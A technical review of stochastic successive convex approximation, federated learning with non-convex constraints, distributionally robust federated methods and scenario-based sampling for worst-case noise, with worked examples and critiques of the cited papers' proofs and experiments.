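Computing the gradient of an expected loss exactly is usually impossible, since each step sees only a few random examples. Yang, Scutari and colleagues (2014), in *A Parallel Stochastic Approximation Method for Nonconvex Multi-Agent Optimization Problems*, extend SCA to an objective $\mathbb E\,f(w,\xi)$, where $\xi$ is random. Their setting is a network of users who each control their own variables, such as transmission powers, and update them in parallel. For a single user, the method keeps a running average of the gradients,

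$$g_t=(1-\rho_t)\,g_{t-1}+\rho_t\nabla f(w_t,\xi_t),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the weight of the newest sample. If the surrogate linearises the whole loss, it is $g_t^\top(w-w_t)+\tau\|w-w_t\|^2$. The second part, called the proximal term, makes the surrogate strongly convex and keeps its minimiser near $w_t$. Where part of $f(w,\xi_t)$ is convex, the surrogate can include that part unchanged, with weight $\rho_t$. The user then moves a fraction $\gamma_{t+1}$ of the way to the minimiser.

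Averaging matters most when there are constraints. Suppose $w$ must lie between 0 and 1, the true slope at $w=0$ is 1, and each sampled slope is either 4 or $-2$ with equal probability. The solution is to stay at 0. With $\tau=1$, a surrogate built from one sample has its minimiser at 0 if the sampled slope is 4 and at 1 if it is $-2$, so on average the method moves towards 0.5. Zero-mean noise in the slope therefore causes a systematic error in the step. A surrogate built from the average slope avoids this error because its minimiser is at 0.

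The two step sizes control different errors. If $\rho$ were constant and the samples independent, the variance of $g_t$ would settle at $\rho/(2-\rho)$ times the variance of one sample, or about 5% for $\rho=0.1$. A small $\rho$ reduces noise, but it also means that $g_t$ averages gradients over roughly the last $1/\rho$ steps, most of them computed at older models. The model moves a distance proportional to $\gamma$ in each step, so those older models are a distance of order $\gamma/\rho$ from the current one.

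Yang and colleagues therefore require both step sizes and their ratio $\gamma_t/\rho_t$ to go to zero. Each step size must also have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. One valid choice is $\gamma_t=t^{-\alpha}$ and $\rho_t=t^{-\beta}$ with $0.5<\beta<\alpha\le1$. If the gradient samples are also unbiased with bounded variance, and the smoothness of the sampled losses doesn't grow too fast, every limit point is a stationary point of the expected loss with probability 1. If the expected loss is convex, every such point is a global minimum. Unlike an earlier stochastic version of SCA, the method needs no upper bound on the loss.

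Yang and colleagues simulated users who share radio frequencies and compared their method with two gradient-based alternatives, tuning the step sizes of all three. All three worked well with five users. With 20 users, the alternatives became very slow, while Yang and colleagues' method was hardly affected. They attribute the difference to keeping the convex part of the problem, since each user's data rate is a concave function of that user's own power.

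The theorem covers an average over $\xi$, not the worst case. Yang and colleagues describe using the method to "robustify" other algorithms, meaning to make them converge despite noisy estimates. That is different from achieving a low loss under the worst noise.

### Stochastic SCA in federated learning

*Sample-based Federated Learning via Mini-batch SSCA* (Ye and Cui, 2021) brought stochastic SCA to federated learning. In each round, the server broadcasts the model, and each client draws a batch of $B$ examples and, without taking any local steps, uploads the sums that the server needs to build the surrogate. The server mixes the new surrogate with the old one, using weights $\rho_t$ and $1-\rho_t$, then minimises the mixture and moves the model towards the minimiser.

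Ye and Cui expect this to converge faster than SGD because SGD uses only first-order information. But the surrogate they use in the experiments is the simple quadratic one, which also contains only gradients. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the surrogate's minimiser and the current model, and $g_t$ now the clients' weighted average gradient in round $t$. Working through their update rules gives

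$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\gamma_td_t,\qquad d_t=(1-\rho_t)(1-\gamma_{t-1})\,d_{t-1}-\frac{\rho_t}{2\tau}\,g_t.$$

This is SGD with momentum, in which each step adds a fraction of the previous step. With the settings for $B=1$, the factor on $d_{t-1}$ reaches about 0.89 by round 100, close to the usual momentum of 0.9.

Ye and Cui tested SCA on MNIST with ten clients and a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and averaged the results over 100 runs of 100 rounds each. SCA converged faster than federated averaging with one local step at the same batch size, and faster than federated averaging with two local steps on batches of half the size, which requires the same computation. The competing methods used plain SGD steps, so the gain may come from momentum rather than from convex approximation. The step sizes also violate a condition of the convergence theorem, which requires the sum of their squares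 to be finite. They shrink like $t^{-0.45}$ or $t^{-0.35}$, and a power of $t$ must shrink faster than $t^{-0.5}$ to meet that condition.

Ye and Cui's condition for privacy is that many different batches could have produced the same upload. This gives little protection with $B=1$, one of the batch sizes they tested, because each hidden unit's gradient is a multiple of the input image. Anyone who sees an upload can generally recover the image except for its brightness. *Sample-based and Feature-based Federated Learning for Unconstrained and Constrained Nonconvex Optimization* (2021) is a longer treatment that extends the approach to clients that hold different features of the same examples.

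### Non-convex constraints in federated learning

The more distinctive part of Ye and Cui's work is a method for problems with non-convex constraints $F_m(w)\le0$, which they say nobody had studied in federated learning. A constraint estimated from random examples can be impossible to satisfy in some rounds, so they allow violations at a price:

$$\min_{w,s}\ F_0(w)+c\sum_ms_m\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad F_m(w)\le s_m,\quad s_m\ge0.$$

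The slack $s_m$ is the amount of violation, and $c$ is now its penalty weight. As before, the server replaces every function with a convex surrogate. The constraint surrogates match the constraints' values and slopes but need not be upper bounds, so the model may violate the constraints during training.

In the experiment, the server looks for the network with the smallest squared weights whose training loss is at most 0.13. This lets the designer set the acceptable loss directly, whereas adding a penalty on the weights to the loss requires finding a suitable penalty coefficient by trial and error. For a given training loss, the constrained method also produced smaller weights than the penalty method. Ye and Cui suggest that the convex objective makes an optimal point easier to reach, although the constraint is still non-convex.

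The first part of Ye and Cui's theorem is that if the slack vanishes for some penalty $c$, the limit is a stationary point of the original problem. The second part, that the slack always vanishes as $c$ goes to infinity, is not true in general. A counterexample is to minimise $w^2$ subject to $w^4-2w^2+0.5w\le-1$, where the left-hand side is the earlier two-valley function. Models near $-1.06$ satisfy the constraint, but near $0.93$ the left-hand side has a local minimum of $-0.52$, so the constraint is violated by $0.48$ and every small move makes the violation worse. For any large $c$, the penalised problem has a stationary point close to $0.93$, and a run that starts there stays there. Ye and Cui advise raising $c$ until the slack is small, so a run that followed this advice here would never end.

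### Adding only the violated constraints

Cutting planes approximate the worst case itself. For uncertain client weights $p$ in a set $\mathcal P$, the worst-case problem is equivalent to

$$\min_{w,h}\ h\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_jp_jF_j(w)\le h\quad\text{for every }p\in\mathcal P.$$

There are infinitely many constraints, but only a few matter near the solution. A cutting-plane method starts with a small number of them, solves the reduced problem and finds the weights that violate $h$ the most. It adds the constraint for those weights, called a cut, and repeats until no weights violate $h$.

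In the two-client example, with losses $w^2/2$ and $3(w-1)^2/2$, suppose the method starts with a single constraint that weights the clients equally. The solution is then $w=0.75$ with $h=0.1875$. Client 1's loss there is 0.281, which exceeds $h$, so the method adds a cut with all the weight on client 1. The new solution is $w\approx0.634$ with $h\approx0.201$. Both clients now have a loss of 0.201, so no weighting violates the constraint and the method stops at the exact worst-case solution.

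Leaving out constraints cannot raise the optimal $h$, so the method bounds the answer before it finishes. After the first solve, the best possible worst-case loss lies between 0.1875, the optimum of the reduced problem, and 0.281, the worst loss of the model found. These bounds require solving the reduced problem globally, which is possible here because both losses are convex.

The largest weighted loss is a convex function of the vector of client losses, and the cuts approximate that function from below. They don't make the losses convex in $w$, so the reduced problem is still non-convex if the $F_j$ come from neural networks. Finding the next cut is easy because the weights enter linearly. But if the constraints were $F(w+\Delta)\le h$ for all noise vectors $\Delta$ in a ball, finding the most violated one would mean solving the original inner maximisation.

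### Cuts without waiting for every client

Jiao, Yang and Song (2022), in *Distributed Distributionally Robust Optimization with Non-Convex Objectives*, combine cuts with gradient steps in a method called ASPIRE-EASE. Each client $j$ has its own model $w_j$, and the server has a global model $z$. A multiplier $\lambda_l$ for each cut $l$ measures how strongly that cut currently influences training, and another set of multipliers pulls the clients' models towards $z$. The server and clients repeat the following steps:

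1. Each client that is ready takes a gradient step on its own model, using the latest values it received, and uploads the model and its loss.
2. As soon as $S$ clients have reported, the server takes gradient steps on $z$, $h$ and the multipliers $\lambda_l$, and broadcasts the results to those clients.
3. These clients update the multipliers that tie their models to $z$.
4. Every $k$ iterations, the server computes the worst weights for the current losses and adds a cut if they violate the existing ones. It drops any cut whose multiplier has been zero for two iterations in a row.

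The server never needs to wait for all clients, provided that each reports at least once in every $\tau$ iterations. At a stationary point, the derivative with respect to $h$ is zero, so the $\lambda_l$ sum to 1. The training weight of client $j$ is then $\sum_l\lambda_lp_j^{(l)}$, a mixture of its weights in the cuts. In the two-client example, the multipliers are 0.732 for the equal-weight cut and 0.268 for the other, which gives client 1 a weight of 0.634. Gradual ascent on the weights finds the same solution.

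Jiao and colleagues restrict the weights to a neighbourhood of a prior guess $q$:

$$|p_j-q_j|\le\tilde p_j,\qquad\sum_j\frac{|p_j-q_j|}{\tilde p_j}\le\Gamma,\qquad\sum_jp_j=1.$$

$\tilde p_j$ caps the change in each client's weight, and $\Gamma$ caps the total change. With ten clients, $q_j=0.1$, $\tilde p_j=0.05$ and $\Gamma=2$, the worst case raises the weight of the client with the largest loss to 0.15 and lowers that of the client with the smallest loss to 0.05. At $\Gamma=0$ the weights stay at $q$. Sorting the clients is enough to find the worst-case weights, so the computation time grows only as $N\log N$ for $N$ clients.

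*Federated Distributionally Robust Optimization with Non-Convex Objectives* (Jiao, Yang and Song, 2023) adds five other sets. Simple lower and upper limits on each weight need just as little computation, but they require $2N$ settings and tend to be too conservative. Ellipsoids and KL balls each need only one radius but take more computation. A Wasserstein ball has $N+N^2$ unknowns, or 10,100 for 100 clients. The paper's version also measures the distance between two clients by the difference between their index numbers, so renumbering the clients would change the worst case. A useful version would need a distance based on the clients' data.

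The 2023 paper also lets the server adjust $S$ during training. If all clients are about equally fast, the server waits for everyone, and if one falls far behind, it continues with fewer. (The printed formula has these two cases the wrong way round, as the accompanying text and example make clear.)

### What ASPIRE-EASE guarantees and how it performed

For non-convex losses, Jiao and colleagues prove that ASPIRE-EASE reaches an $\varepsilon$-stationary point within on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ iterations, or a million for $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants. Part of the bound grows with the cube of the maximum number of cuts, which is a reason to drop inactive ones. Lin, Jin and Jordan's bound for gradient descent-ascent has the same exponent, but the two results use different measures of stationarity.

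The proof assumes that the server's variables move by at least a fixed amount in every iteration until the method reaches the target accuracy. This seems hard to check in advance. The guarantee also applies to the problem defined by the cuts the server has at the end, and the server stops adding cuts after a preset number of iterations, $T_1$. If $T_1$ came before the first new cut in the two-client example, training would settle at 0.75, the solution for the average loss. A final search for violated weights would detect this and requires only one more sort.

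The experiments trained neural networks on three datasets for recognising people's activities from motion sensors, and logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST. The server updated its variables after every message ($S=1$). The table gives test accuracy on the worst client, averaged over ten runs. DRFA-Prox is DRFA with a penalty that keeps the weights near the prior.

| Method | SHL | Person Activity | Chest accelerometer | Fashion-MNIST |
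|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 69.96% | 56.28% | 49.53% | 66.58% |
| Agnostic federated learning | 78.11% | 58.39% | 54.56% | 77.32% |
| DRFA-Prox | 78.34% | 58.62% | 54.61% | 77.95% |
| ASPIRE-EASE | 79.16% | 59.43% | 56.31% | 78.82% |

Most of the improvement over federated averaging comes from the worst-case objective, which all three of the other methods share. ASPIRE-EASE improves on DRFA-Prox by 0.8 to 1.7 points. On SHL the difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which is 1.1 points for ASPIRE-EASE and 1.5 for DRFA-Prox. In simulations with different delays for each client, ASPIRE-EASE generally converged faster, mainly because it is asynchronous and partly because it drops inactive cuts.

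A second test added malicious clients that tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model assign certain inputs to a class the attacker chose. The table gives the share of these inputs for which the attack succeeded.

| Method | SHL | Person Activity | Chest accelerometer | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 38.15% | 33.25% | 55.39% | 82.04% |
| Agnostic federated learning | 68.63% | 43.66% | 75.81% | 90.04% |
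| DRFA-Prox | 21.23% | 27.27% | 30.79% | 63.24% |
| ASPIRE-EASE | 9.17% | 22.36% | 14.51% | 45.10% |

Agnostic training made the attack more successful on every dataset, as expected from an objective that gives more weight to clients with large losses. Jiao and colleagues attribute ASPIRE-EASE's low attack success rates to the prior, which lets it give malicious clients less weight. The caps $\tilde p_j$ limit how much weight any client can gain, but if the attackers' losses are large, as the agnostic result suggests, a uniform prior would still give them more weight than equal weighting does. ASPIRE-EASE would then need a prior that already singles out the suspicious clients to beat federated averaging. Even with ASPIRE-EASE, the attack on Fashion-MNIST succeeded almost half the time.

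## Does sampling the noise find the worst case?

SCA can minimise a worst case over a finite list of noise vectors, but a ball contains infinitely many. The easiest way to get a finite list is to draw noise vectors at random. Whether this leads to a robust model depends on how the samples are used and how many weights the model has.

### Averages, maxima and constraints

Let $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_N$ be random noise vectors. Sample average approximation replaces an expected loss with the average over the draws. Another option is to minimise the largest loss among them. The two problems are

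$$\min_w\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^NF(w+\Delta_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_w\max_{i\le N}F(w+\Delta_i).$$

The scenario method turns each draw $\Delta_i$ into a constraint, $F(w+\Delta_i)\le h$, and minimises some objective subject to all of them. If the objective is $h$, this is the same as minimising the sampled maximum.

In the two-client example, let each client's noise be $0.25$ or $-0.25$. Averaging each client's loss over both values gives $w=0.75$, the same answer as without noise. Taking each client's larger loss gives $w=0.875$, the same answer as for separate worst cases. For the scenario method, suppose we minimize the average noise-free loss while keeping client 1's loss at most 0.4 under either noise value. The constraint requires $w+0.25\le\sqrt{0.8}$, so the solution is $w\approx0.644$.

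Yang and colleagues point out that sample average approximation may produce a problem that nobody can solve globally if the loss is non-convex, so people use it mostly for convex problems. Neural-network training is an exception when a local solution is acceptable, since the average training loss is a sample average approximation of the expected loss on new data.

The average loss is easy to estimate by sampling. If the loss has standard deviation $s$ across draws of the noise, its average over $N$ independent draws has a typical error of $s/\sqrt N$, regardless of how many weights the model has. With 10,000 draws, the error is 1% of $s$.

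The sampled maximum can never exceed the true maximum, so its errors don't cancel. The minimum of the sampled problem is therefore at most the true worst-case optimum, and a model trained on sampled noise looks safer than it is.

### One random noise vector per round

Ang and colleagues combine sampling with SCA to solve their worst-case problem. Round $t$ of their algorithm works like this:

1. Client $j$ draws one random noise vector $\Delta_j^t$ with squared length $\sigma_w^2$, so it lies on the surface of the ball.
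2. The client minimises the surrogate
$$\rho_tF_j(w+\Delta_j^t)+\lambda\|w-w_t\|^2+(1-\rho_t)(w-w_t)^\top G_j^{t-1}$$
and moves a fraction $\gamma_{t+1}$ of the way from $w_t$ to the minimiser.
3. It updates its running average of gradients, $G_j^t=(1-\rho_t)G_j^{t-1}+\rho_t\nabla F_j(w_t+\Delta_j^t)$.
4. The server averages the clients' models, weighted by their numbers of examples, and broadcasts the result.

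Apart from the averaging at the server, this is the stochastic SCA of Yang and colleagues with the noise as the random quantity. They designed it for an expected loss, and it still targets the expected loss when applied to a worst-case problem. None of the four steps favours harmful noise, because each draw enters the surrogate with weight $\rho_t$ whether it raises or lowers the loss, and the client never compares draws.

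To see where the algorithm leads, let $\rho_t$ go to zero, as the step-size rules require. The sampled loss then drops out of the surrogate, whose minimiser approaches $w_t-G_j^{t-1}/(2\lambda)$. Averaged over the clients, this is a gradient step, and the $G_j$ estimate the gradient of the average loss over the sphere. The algorithm therefore targets

$$\min_w\sum_j\frac{n_j}{n}\,\mathbb E_{\|\Delta\|=\sigma_w}F_j(w+\Delta),$$

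where $n_j/n$ is client $j$'s share of the examples.

In the two-client example with $\sigma_w=0.25$, suppose training starts at the worst-case answer, 0.875. Averaged over the noise, the clients' gradients are 0.875 and $3(0.875-1)=-0.375$. Their mean is 0.25, so the model moves towards 0.75. Under each client's worst noise, the gradients would be 1.125 and $-1.125$, which cancel, so the model would stay at 0.875.

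For a quadratic loss with second-derivative matrix $H$ and $d$ weights, averaging over the sphere adds $\sigma_w^2\operatorname{tr}H/(2d)$ to the loss. In high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is nearly Gaussian with variance $\sigma_w^2/d$. The algorithm is thus a reasonable way to train for average noise, but it doesn't protect against the worst noise. It also avoids the errors in the regulariser that Ang and colleagues use to train for average noise.

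### Is the worst noise on the surface?

Ang and colleagues draw the noise from the surface of the ball because, they write, the worst noise lies there. This is true of convex losses, because any point inside the ball is on a line segment between two surface points, and a convex function is at least as large at one end of the segment as anywhere in between.

With a non-convex loss, the worst noise can lie inside the ball of allowed noise rather than on its surface. For example, suppose $F(w)=-\cos w$, the model is at $w=\pi-0.5$, and the noise has length at most 1. Noise of $+0.5$ raises the loss to its maximum of 1. The two surface points, $+1$ and $-1$, give losses of only 0.88 and 0.07, so sampling only the surface would never find the worst case.

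Even for a convex loss, many surface points may be harmless. If the loss is linear, half of them lower it.

### The convergence proof and its rate

Ang and colleagues chose SCA because the loss is non-convex, but their convergence proof assumes a convex loss. The proof gives an error of order $\gamma_t=t^{-\alpha}$ after $t$ rounds, with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1. When $\alpha<1$, this shrinks more slowly than the $1/t$ of gradient descent without noise, although they state that their method "converges at a higher speed". With $\alpha=0.75$ and 10,000 rounds, $t^{-\alpha}$ is 0.001 and $1/t$ is 0.0001.

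The proof does not establish even the slower rate. It assumes that the distance between the model and the surrogate's minimiser stays above some $W>0$, and derives that every late round lowers the loss by at least a constant times $\gamma_t$. Since the step sizes $t^{-\alpha}$ have an infinite sum, the loss would fall without limit, which is impossible for a loss with a minimum. This contradiction can show that the distance doesn't stay above any fixed $W$, but it gives no rate. The paper gets a rate by summing the $\gamma_t$ as a geometric series, as if the round number were an exponent.

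The bound is also on the surrogate loss, which changes every round with the new noise and the new $w_t$. A small gap in the surrogate does not bound the worst-case loss.

The accepted journal manuscript, hosted by the University of Warwick, has the same algorithm as the 2019 preprint and repeats the claims about the saddle point, the surface and the higher speed. It adds that for non-convex losses, convergence in the worst-case design "is not clear". As a remedy, Ang and colleagues suggest linearising the non-convex part of the loss, as in the original stochastic SCA, and say this has a proven rate of $1/t$. The 2014 version of the theorem by Yang and colleagues proves convergence to stationary points but states no rate. With either surrogate, the objective would still be an average over noise.

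Keeping the whole sampled loss in the surrogate is a minor problem. If the gradient of $F_j$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the term $\lambda\|w-w_t\|^2$ makes the surrogate strongly convex whenever $\rho_t<2\lambda/L$. Since $\rho_t$ goes to zero, the surrogate can be non-convex only in a finite number of early rounds.

### The test on odd and even digits

Ang and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST, classifying digits as odd or even. They used a support vector machine, here a linear classifier with a convex loss, and distributed the images randomly among the clients. The noise had squared length 1. The baselines were centralised gradient descent without noise and ordinary federated training with noise.

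The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give the numbers in the text. Over 35 rounds, the sampled method was more accurate than ordinary federated training and approached the noise-free baseline. Across runs with 5 to 500 clients, both methods became less accurate as the number of clients increased, but the sampled method's lead grew.

The tests used random noise on the sphere and did not include a search for the most harmful noise. A method that trains for average noise should do well in such a test, so the results are weak evidence about the worst case. For this convex loss, using a few gradient steps to re-aim the noise while keeping its length fixed would have made the test much harder.

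The gain may not come from training with noise either. The sampled method averages its gradients over many rounds and shrinks its steps, and both reduce the effect of random errors in any training method. A run with the same averaging and step sizes but with $\Delta_j^t=0$ in the surrogate would separate their contribution from that of the noise. The printed update also starts from the exact $w_t$, so noise enters only through the surrogate, whereas the ordinary baseline uses the noisy model it receives as if it were the true one. If the simulations followed the printed rule, the two methods weren't tested under the same noise.

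### Random noise in high dimensions

Drawing many noise vectors per round and keeping the worst repairs the method for a model with few weights, but not for one with many, because in high dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, including that of the gradient.

Where the loss is nearly linear, noise of length $r$ raises it by $r\|\nabla F\|c$, where the alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the noise and the gradient. The worst noise has $c = 1$, while for a random direction in $d$ dimensions $c$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. The table gives the chance that a single random draw raises the loss by at least half as much as the worst noise.

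| Weights | Typical alignment | Chance of alignment of at least 1/2 | Draws needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 33% | 3 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 5.9% | 17 |
| 100 | 0.10 | $5\times10^{-8}$ | $2\times10^{7}$ |
| 784 | 0.036 | $3.5\times10^{-51}$ | $3\times10^{50}$ |

A simple bound confirms the scale. The chance of an alignment of at least $c$ is at most $e^{-dc^2/2}$. For $d=784$ and $c=1/2$ this is $e^{-98}$, so the search needs at least about $10^{42}$ draws.

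Drawing more random vectors improves the result very slowly. In 784 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random vectors has an alignment of about 0.12 with the gradient, and the best of a million has about 0.17. Computing the gradient once gives the direction with alignment 1, so random search makes little sense when the loss is differentiable.

Whether sampling finds the worst case also depends on the shape of the loss. At the minimum of $\|w\|^2/2$, all noise of a given length is equally harmful, so one draw is enough. If the loss at a minimum curves in only one of 784 directions, the harm is proportional to the noise's squared alignment with that direction, and the most harmful of a million draws does about 3% of the worst possible harm.

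Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case*, measured the effect of dimension on a problem with a known answer:

$$\min_{0\le x\le1}\ \max_{\theta\in[-1,1]^n}\left(x\|\theta\|_\infty-\|\theta\|_\infty^2\right),$$

where $\|\theta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value among the coordinates of $\theta$. For fixed $x$, the worst $\theta$ has $\|\theta\|_\infty=x/2$ and gives $x^2/4$, so the best choice is $x=0$, with value 0. They drew $\theta$ uniformly from the cube, solved the sampled problem and averaged the error over 25 repetitions. With a million samples, the error was about 0.25 for $n=20$ and about 0.5 for $n=50$.

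The sampled problem also has its minimum at $x=0$, where the objective is $-\|\theta\|_\infty^2$, so these errors depend on the sample closest to the centre of the cube. The chance that all $n$ coordinates of a sample lie within $s$ of zero is $s^n$, so the smallest $\|\theta\|_\infty$ among $m$ samples is about $m^{-1/n}$, and the error is about $m^{-2/n}$. For a million samples, this gives 0.25 in 20 dimensions and 0.58 in 50. Reducing the error to 0.01 in 20 dimensions would take about $10^{20}$ samples.

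The problem is convex in $x$ and has a single decision variable, so the difficulty comes entirely from the dimension of $\theta$. The worst $\theta$ is also at the centre of the set, so sampling from the surface would never find it.

### What 160,000 samples can promise

The scenario method comes with a guarantee whose sample size does not depend on the dimension of the noise. Assif P. K. and colleagues take the formula from Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*. If the loss is convex in $w$ for every noise vector, it is enough to draw

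$$N\ge\frac2\varepsilon\left(\ln\frac1\beta+d\right)$$

samples, where $d$ is the number of decision variables. With probability at least $1-\beta$ over the samples, a fresh random draw then violates the solution's constraint with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For 784 weights, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=10^{-6}$, this is about 160,000 samples. (The bound $h$ is one more variable, which hardly changes the number.)

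For a fixed model, let $h$ be the largest of $N$ sampled losses. One more draw is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $N+1$, so the chance that it exceeds $h$ is at most $1/(N+1)$. Training adjusts the model to the samples, which weakens this argument. But in a convex problem with $d$ variables, at most $d$ constraints determine the solution, so the chance of a violation is, on average, at most $d/(N+1)$, or about 0.5% here.

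The small sample size is consistent with the table of alignments because the guarantee limits how often the loss exceeds $h$, but not by how much. In 784 dimensions, random noise does at least half the worst harm with probability $3.5\times10^{-51}$, which is too rare to affect a guarantee about 99% of draws. Where the loss is nearly linear, 99% of random draws raise it by less than 8.3% of the increase the worst noise would cause.

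If rare violations are acceptable, as they may be with random channel noise, the scenario method fits the problem better than the worst-case objective. It does not protect against an adversary, who can choose noise from the remaining 1%. Its guarantee also applies only to the distribution that generated the samples, which may not cover a systematic error in the real channel.

Approximating the true worst-case optimum requires a number of samples that depends on the probability $p$ of drawing noise whose loss is within the desired accuracy of the maximum. Assif P. K. and colleagues replace $\varepsilon$ in the formula with the smallest such $p$ over all models. If the desired accuracy is half the worst harm, $p$ is at most $3.5\times10^{-51}$ for a nearly linear loss with 784 weights, and the formula requires more than $10^{53}$ samples.

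The sampled optimum can stay wrong however many samples one draws. Assif P. K. and colleagues give an example in which the loss is $x-\theta$, clipped to lie between $-1$ and 0, and $\theta$ is Gaussian. (The printed formula has the sign of the middle part reversed.) For every $x$, a low enough $\theta$ makes the loss 0, so the true worst-case loss is always 0. But if $x$ is at least 1 below the smallest sampled $\theta$, every sampled loss is $-1$, so the sampled optimum is $-1$ for any finite sample. They show that this can't happen if the set of models is closed and bounded, the loss is continuous and the sampling distribution reaches every part of the uncertainty set.

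For a network with a million weights and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$, the formula calls for about 200 million noise vectors. But the formula doesn't apply to such a network, because its loss is not convex.

### Scenario guarantees without convexity

In a non-convex problem, any number of constraints can determine the solution. The function $w^4-2w^2+0.5w$ from earlier has its global minimum near $-1.06$ and a local minimum near $0.93$. With the constraint $w\ge0$, the best feasible point is the local minimum. The constraint is inactive there, since small moves in either direction are allowed, but deleting it would move the solution to the global minimum. In a convex problem, deleting an inactive constraint never changes the optimal value.

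*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that as many as $N$ samples may determine the solution. One remedy is to count these samples after solving the problem, as *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization for Automated Controller Tuning with Probabilistic Performance Guarantees* (2020) does. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) developed this approach for non-convex problems, and Garatti and Campi (2023) strengthened the theory in *Non-convex scenario optimization*.

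A simple version of the guarantee takes a few lines to derive. Suppose that $k$ of the $N$ samples would have led to the same solution on their own. The other $N-k$ samples are then a fresh test of it. If its violation probability were above $\varepsilon$, it would pass that test with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}$. There are $\binom Nk$ ways to choose the $k$ samples, so one picks $\varepsilon_k$ to satisfy

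$$\binom Nk(1-\varepsilon_k)^{N-k}=\frac\beta N.$$

The total chance of error, summed over the $N$ possible values of $k$ below $N$, is at most $\beta$. The table gives the result for $N=160{,}000$ and $\beta=10^{-6}$.

| Samples that determine the solution | Bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| 784 | 3.1% |
| 16,000 | 30% |
| 80,000 | 75% |
| 160,000 | none |

This guarantee is about three times as weak as the convex one if the solution depends on only 784 samples, and nearly useless if it depends on half of them.

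*Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) points out that this type of guarantee holds for any feasible solution, not only a global optimum. That matters for neural networks, where training finds local solutions at best. In that paper's test on power-plant scheduling, a deliberately suboptimal solution always had a lower violation probability than the optimal one, because it stayed further from the constraints. One can look for the $k$ samples by deleting a sample, repeating the training and checking whether the same model results, but for a neural network each check takes a complete training run.

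When noise is easy to simulate, one can use a much simpler test. After training the model by any method, one can fix a bound $h$ and draw 1,375 fresh noise vectors. If none of them pushes the loss above $h$, the violation probability is at most 1% with the same confidence, because $0.99^{1375}$ is just below $10^{-6}$. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of weights or on convexity. Scenario theory is more useful when samples are too scarce to set any aside for testing.

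Assif P. K. and colleagues prove a guarantee for non-convex problems that one can compute in advance. It requires

$$m\ge\frac1p\left(\ln\frac1\beta+\ln\mathcal N\right)$$

samples. Here $\mathcal N$ is the number of representative models needed for every model's loss to be close to that of a representative under all noise vectors. The probability $p$ is the smallest chance, over all models, of drawing noise that gives a loss above a level just below the true optimum. If 100 values for each of 784 weights are enough, $\ln\mathcal N$ is about 3,610, and $p=0.01$ would require about 360,000 samples. Non-convexity therefore adds little to this bound. The obstacle is again that $p$ can be astronomically small when the noise has many dimensions.

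The theorem also assumes a global solution of the sampled problem, and it bounds only the optimal value. Suppose common noise gives every model a loss of 0, while rare noise gives model A a loss of 0 and model B a loss of 10. A sample without the rare noise gives the right optimal value, 0, but A and B have the same loss on it.

### Guiding the samples towards harmful noise

Exponential weighting uses the sampled losses to decide which draws should count. It minimises

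$$\frac1\alpha\ln\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^Ne^{\alpha F(w+\Delta_i)}\right),$$

which tends to the sampled average as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and to the sampled maximum as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients at the noisy models, with the same softmax weights that Luo and colleagues give to clients. Applied to each client in the two-client example, with noise of $\pm0.25$, it gives $w\approx0.770$ for $\alpha=1$, 0.844 for $\alpha=10$ and 0.875 for $\alpha=100$.

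Reweighting can't supply noise vectors that are missing from the sample. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ per coordinate and a linear loss, exponential weighting has the same effect as shifting all the noise by $\alpha s^2\nabla F$. The shift grows in proportion to $\alpha$, but estimating the effect of a shift of length $l$ from unshifted noise takes roughly $e^{l^2/(2s^2)}$ draws. For $l=5s$, that is about 270,000 draws. In 784 dimensions, a shift as long as a typical noise vector has $l=28s$ and takes about $10^{170}$ draws.

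Sinkhorn distributionally robust optimisation, which Jie Wang, Rui Gao and Yao Xie proposed in 2021, applies exponential weighting to shifted data. It adds an entropy term to the Wasserstein distance, which forces the worst distribution to spread out instead of moving each data point to a single position. For a data point $x_0$, a price $\gamma$ on transport and a spread parameter $\kappa$, the inner maximum becomes, up to a constant,

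$$\gamma\kappa\,\ln\mathbb E_z\,e^{\ell(w;z)/(\gamma\kappa)},$$

where $z$ has a density proportional to $e^{-c(x_0,z)/\kappa}$. With squared distance as the cost $c$, one draws $z$ from a Gaussian around $x_0$ with variance $\kappa/2$ in each coordinate. As $\kappa$ goes to zero, the formula approaches the maximum of $\ell(w;z)-\gamma c(x_0,z)$, the penalised problem from before.

The formula does not require concavity in the data, so it applies even when the transport penalty is too weak to guarantee that gradient ascent finds the worst shift. However, it requires estimating the expected value of an exponential. For a linear loss whose worst penalised shift has length 1, this takes roughly $e^{1/\kappa}$ draws, which is 3 for $\kappa=1$, 22,000 for $\kappa=0.1$ and about $10^{43}$ for $\kappa=0.01$. A larger spread reduces the number of draws needed but moves the objective away from the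 worst case. Replacing the expectation with a sample average also underestimates the objective on average, because the logarithm is concave.

A more effective way to guide the samples is to move them with the gradient. Langevin sampling repeats the step

$$\Delta\leftarrow\Delta+\eta\left(\nabla F(w+\Delta)-2\gamma\Delta\right)+\sqrt{2\eta\tau}\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\tau$ is called the temperature. For small steps and a penalty strong enough to keep the samples from escaping to infinity, their long-run density is proportional to $e^{(F(w+\Delta)-\gamma\|\Delta\|^2)/\tau}$. At a low temperature, they concentrate around the maximum of the penalised loss.

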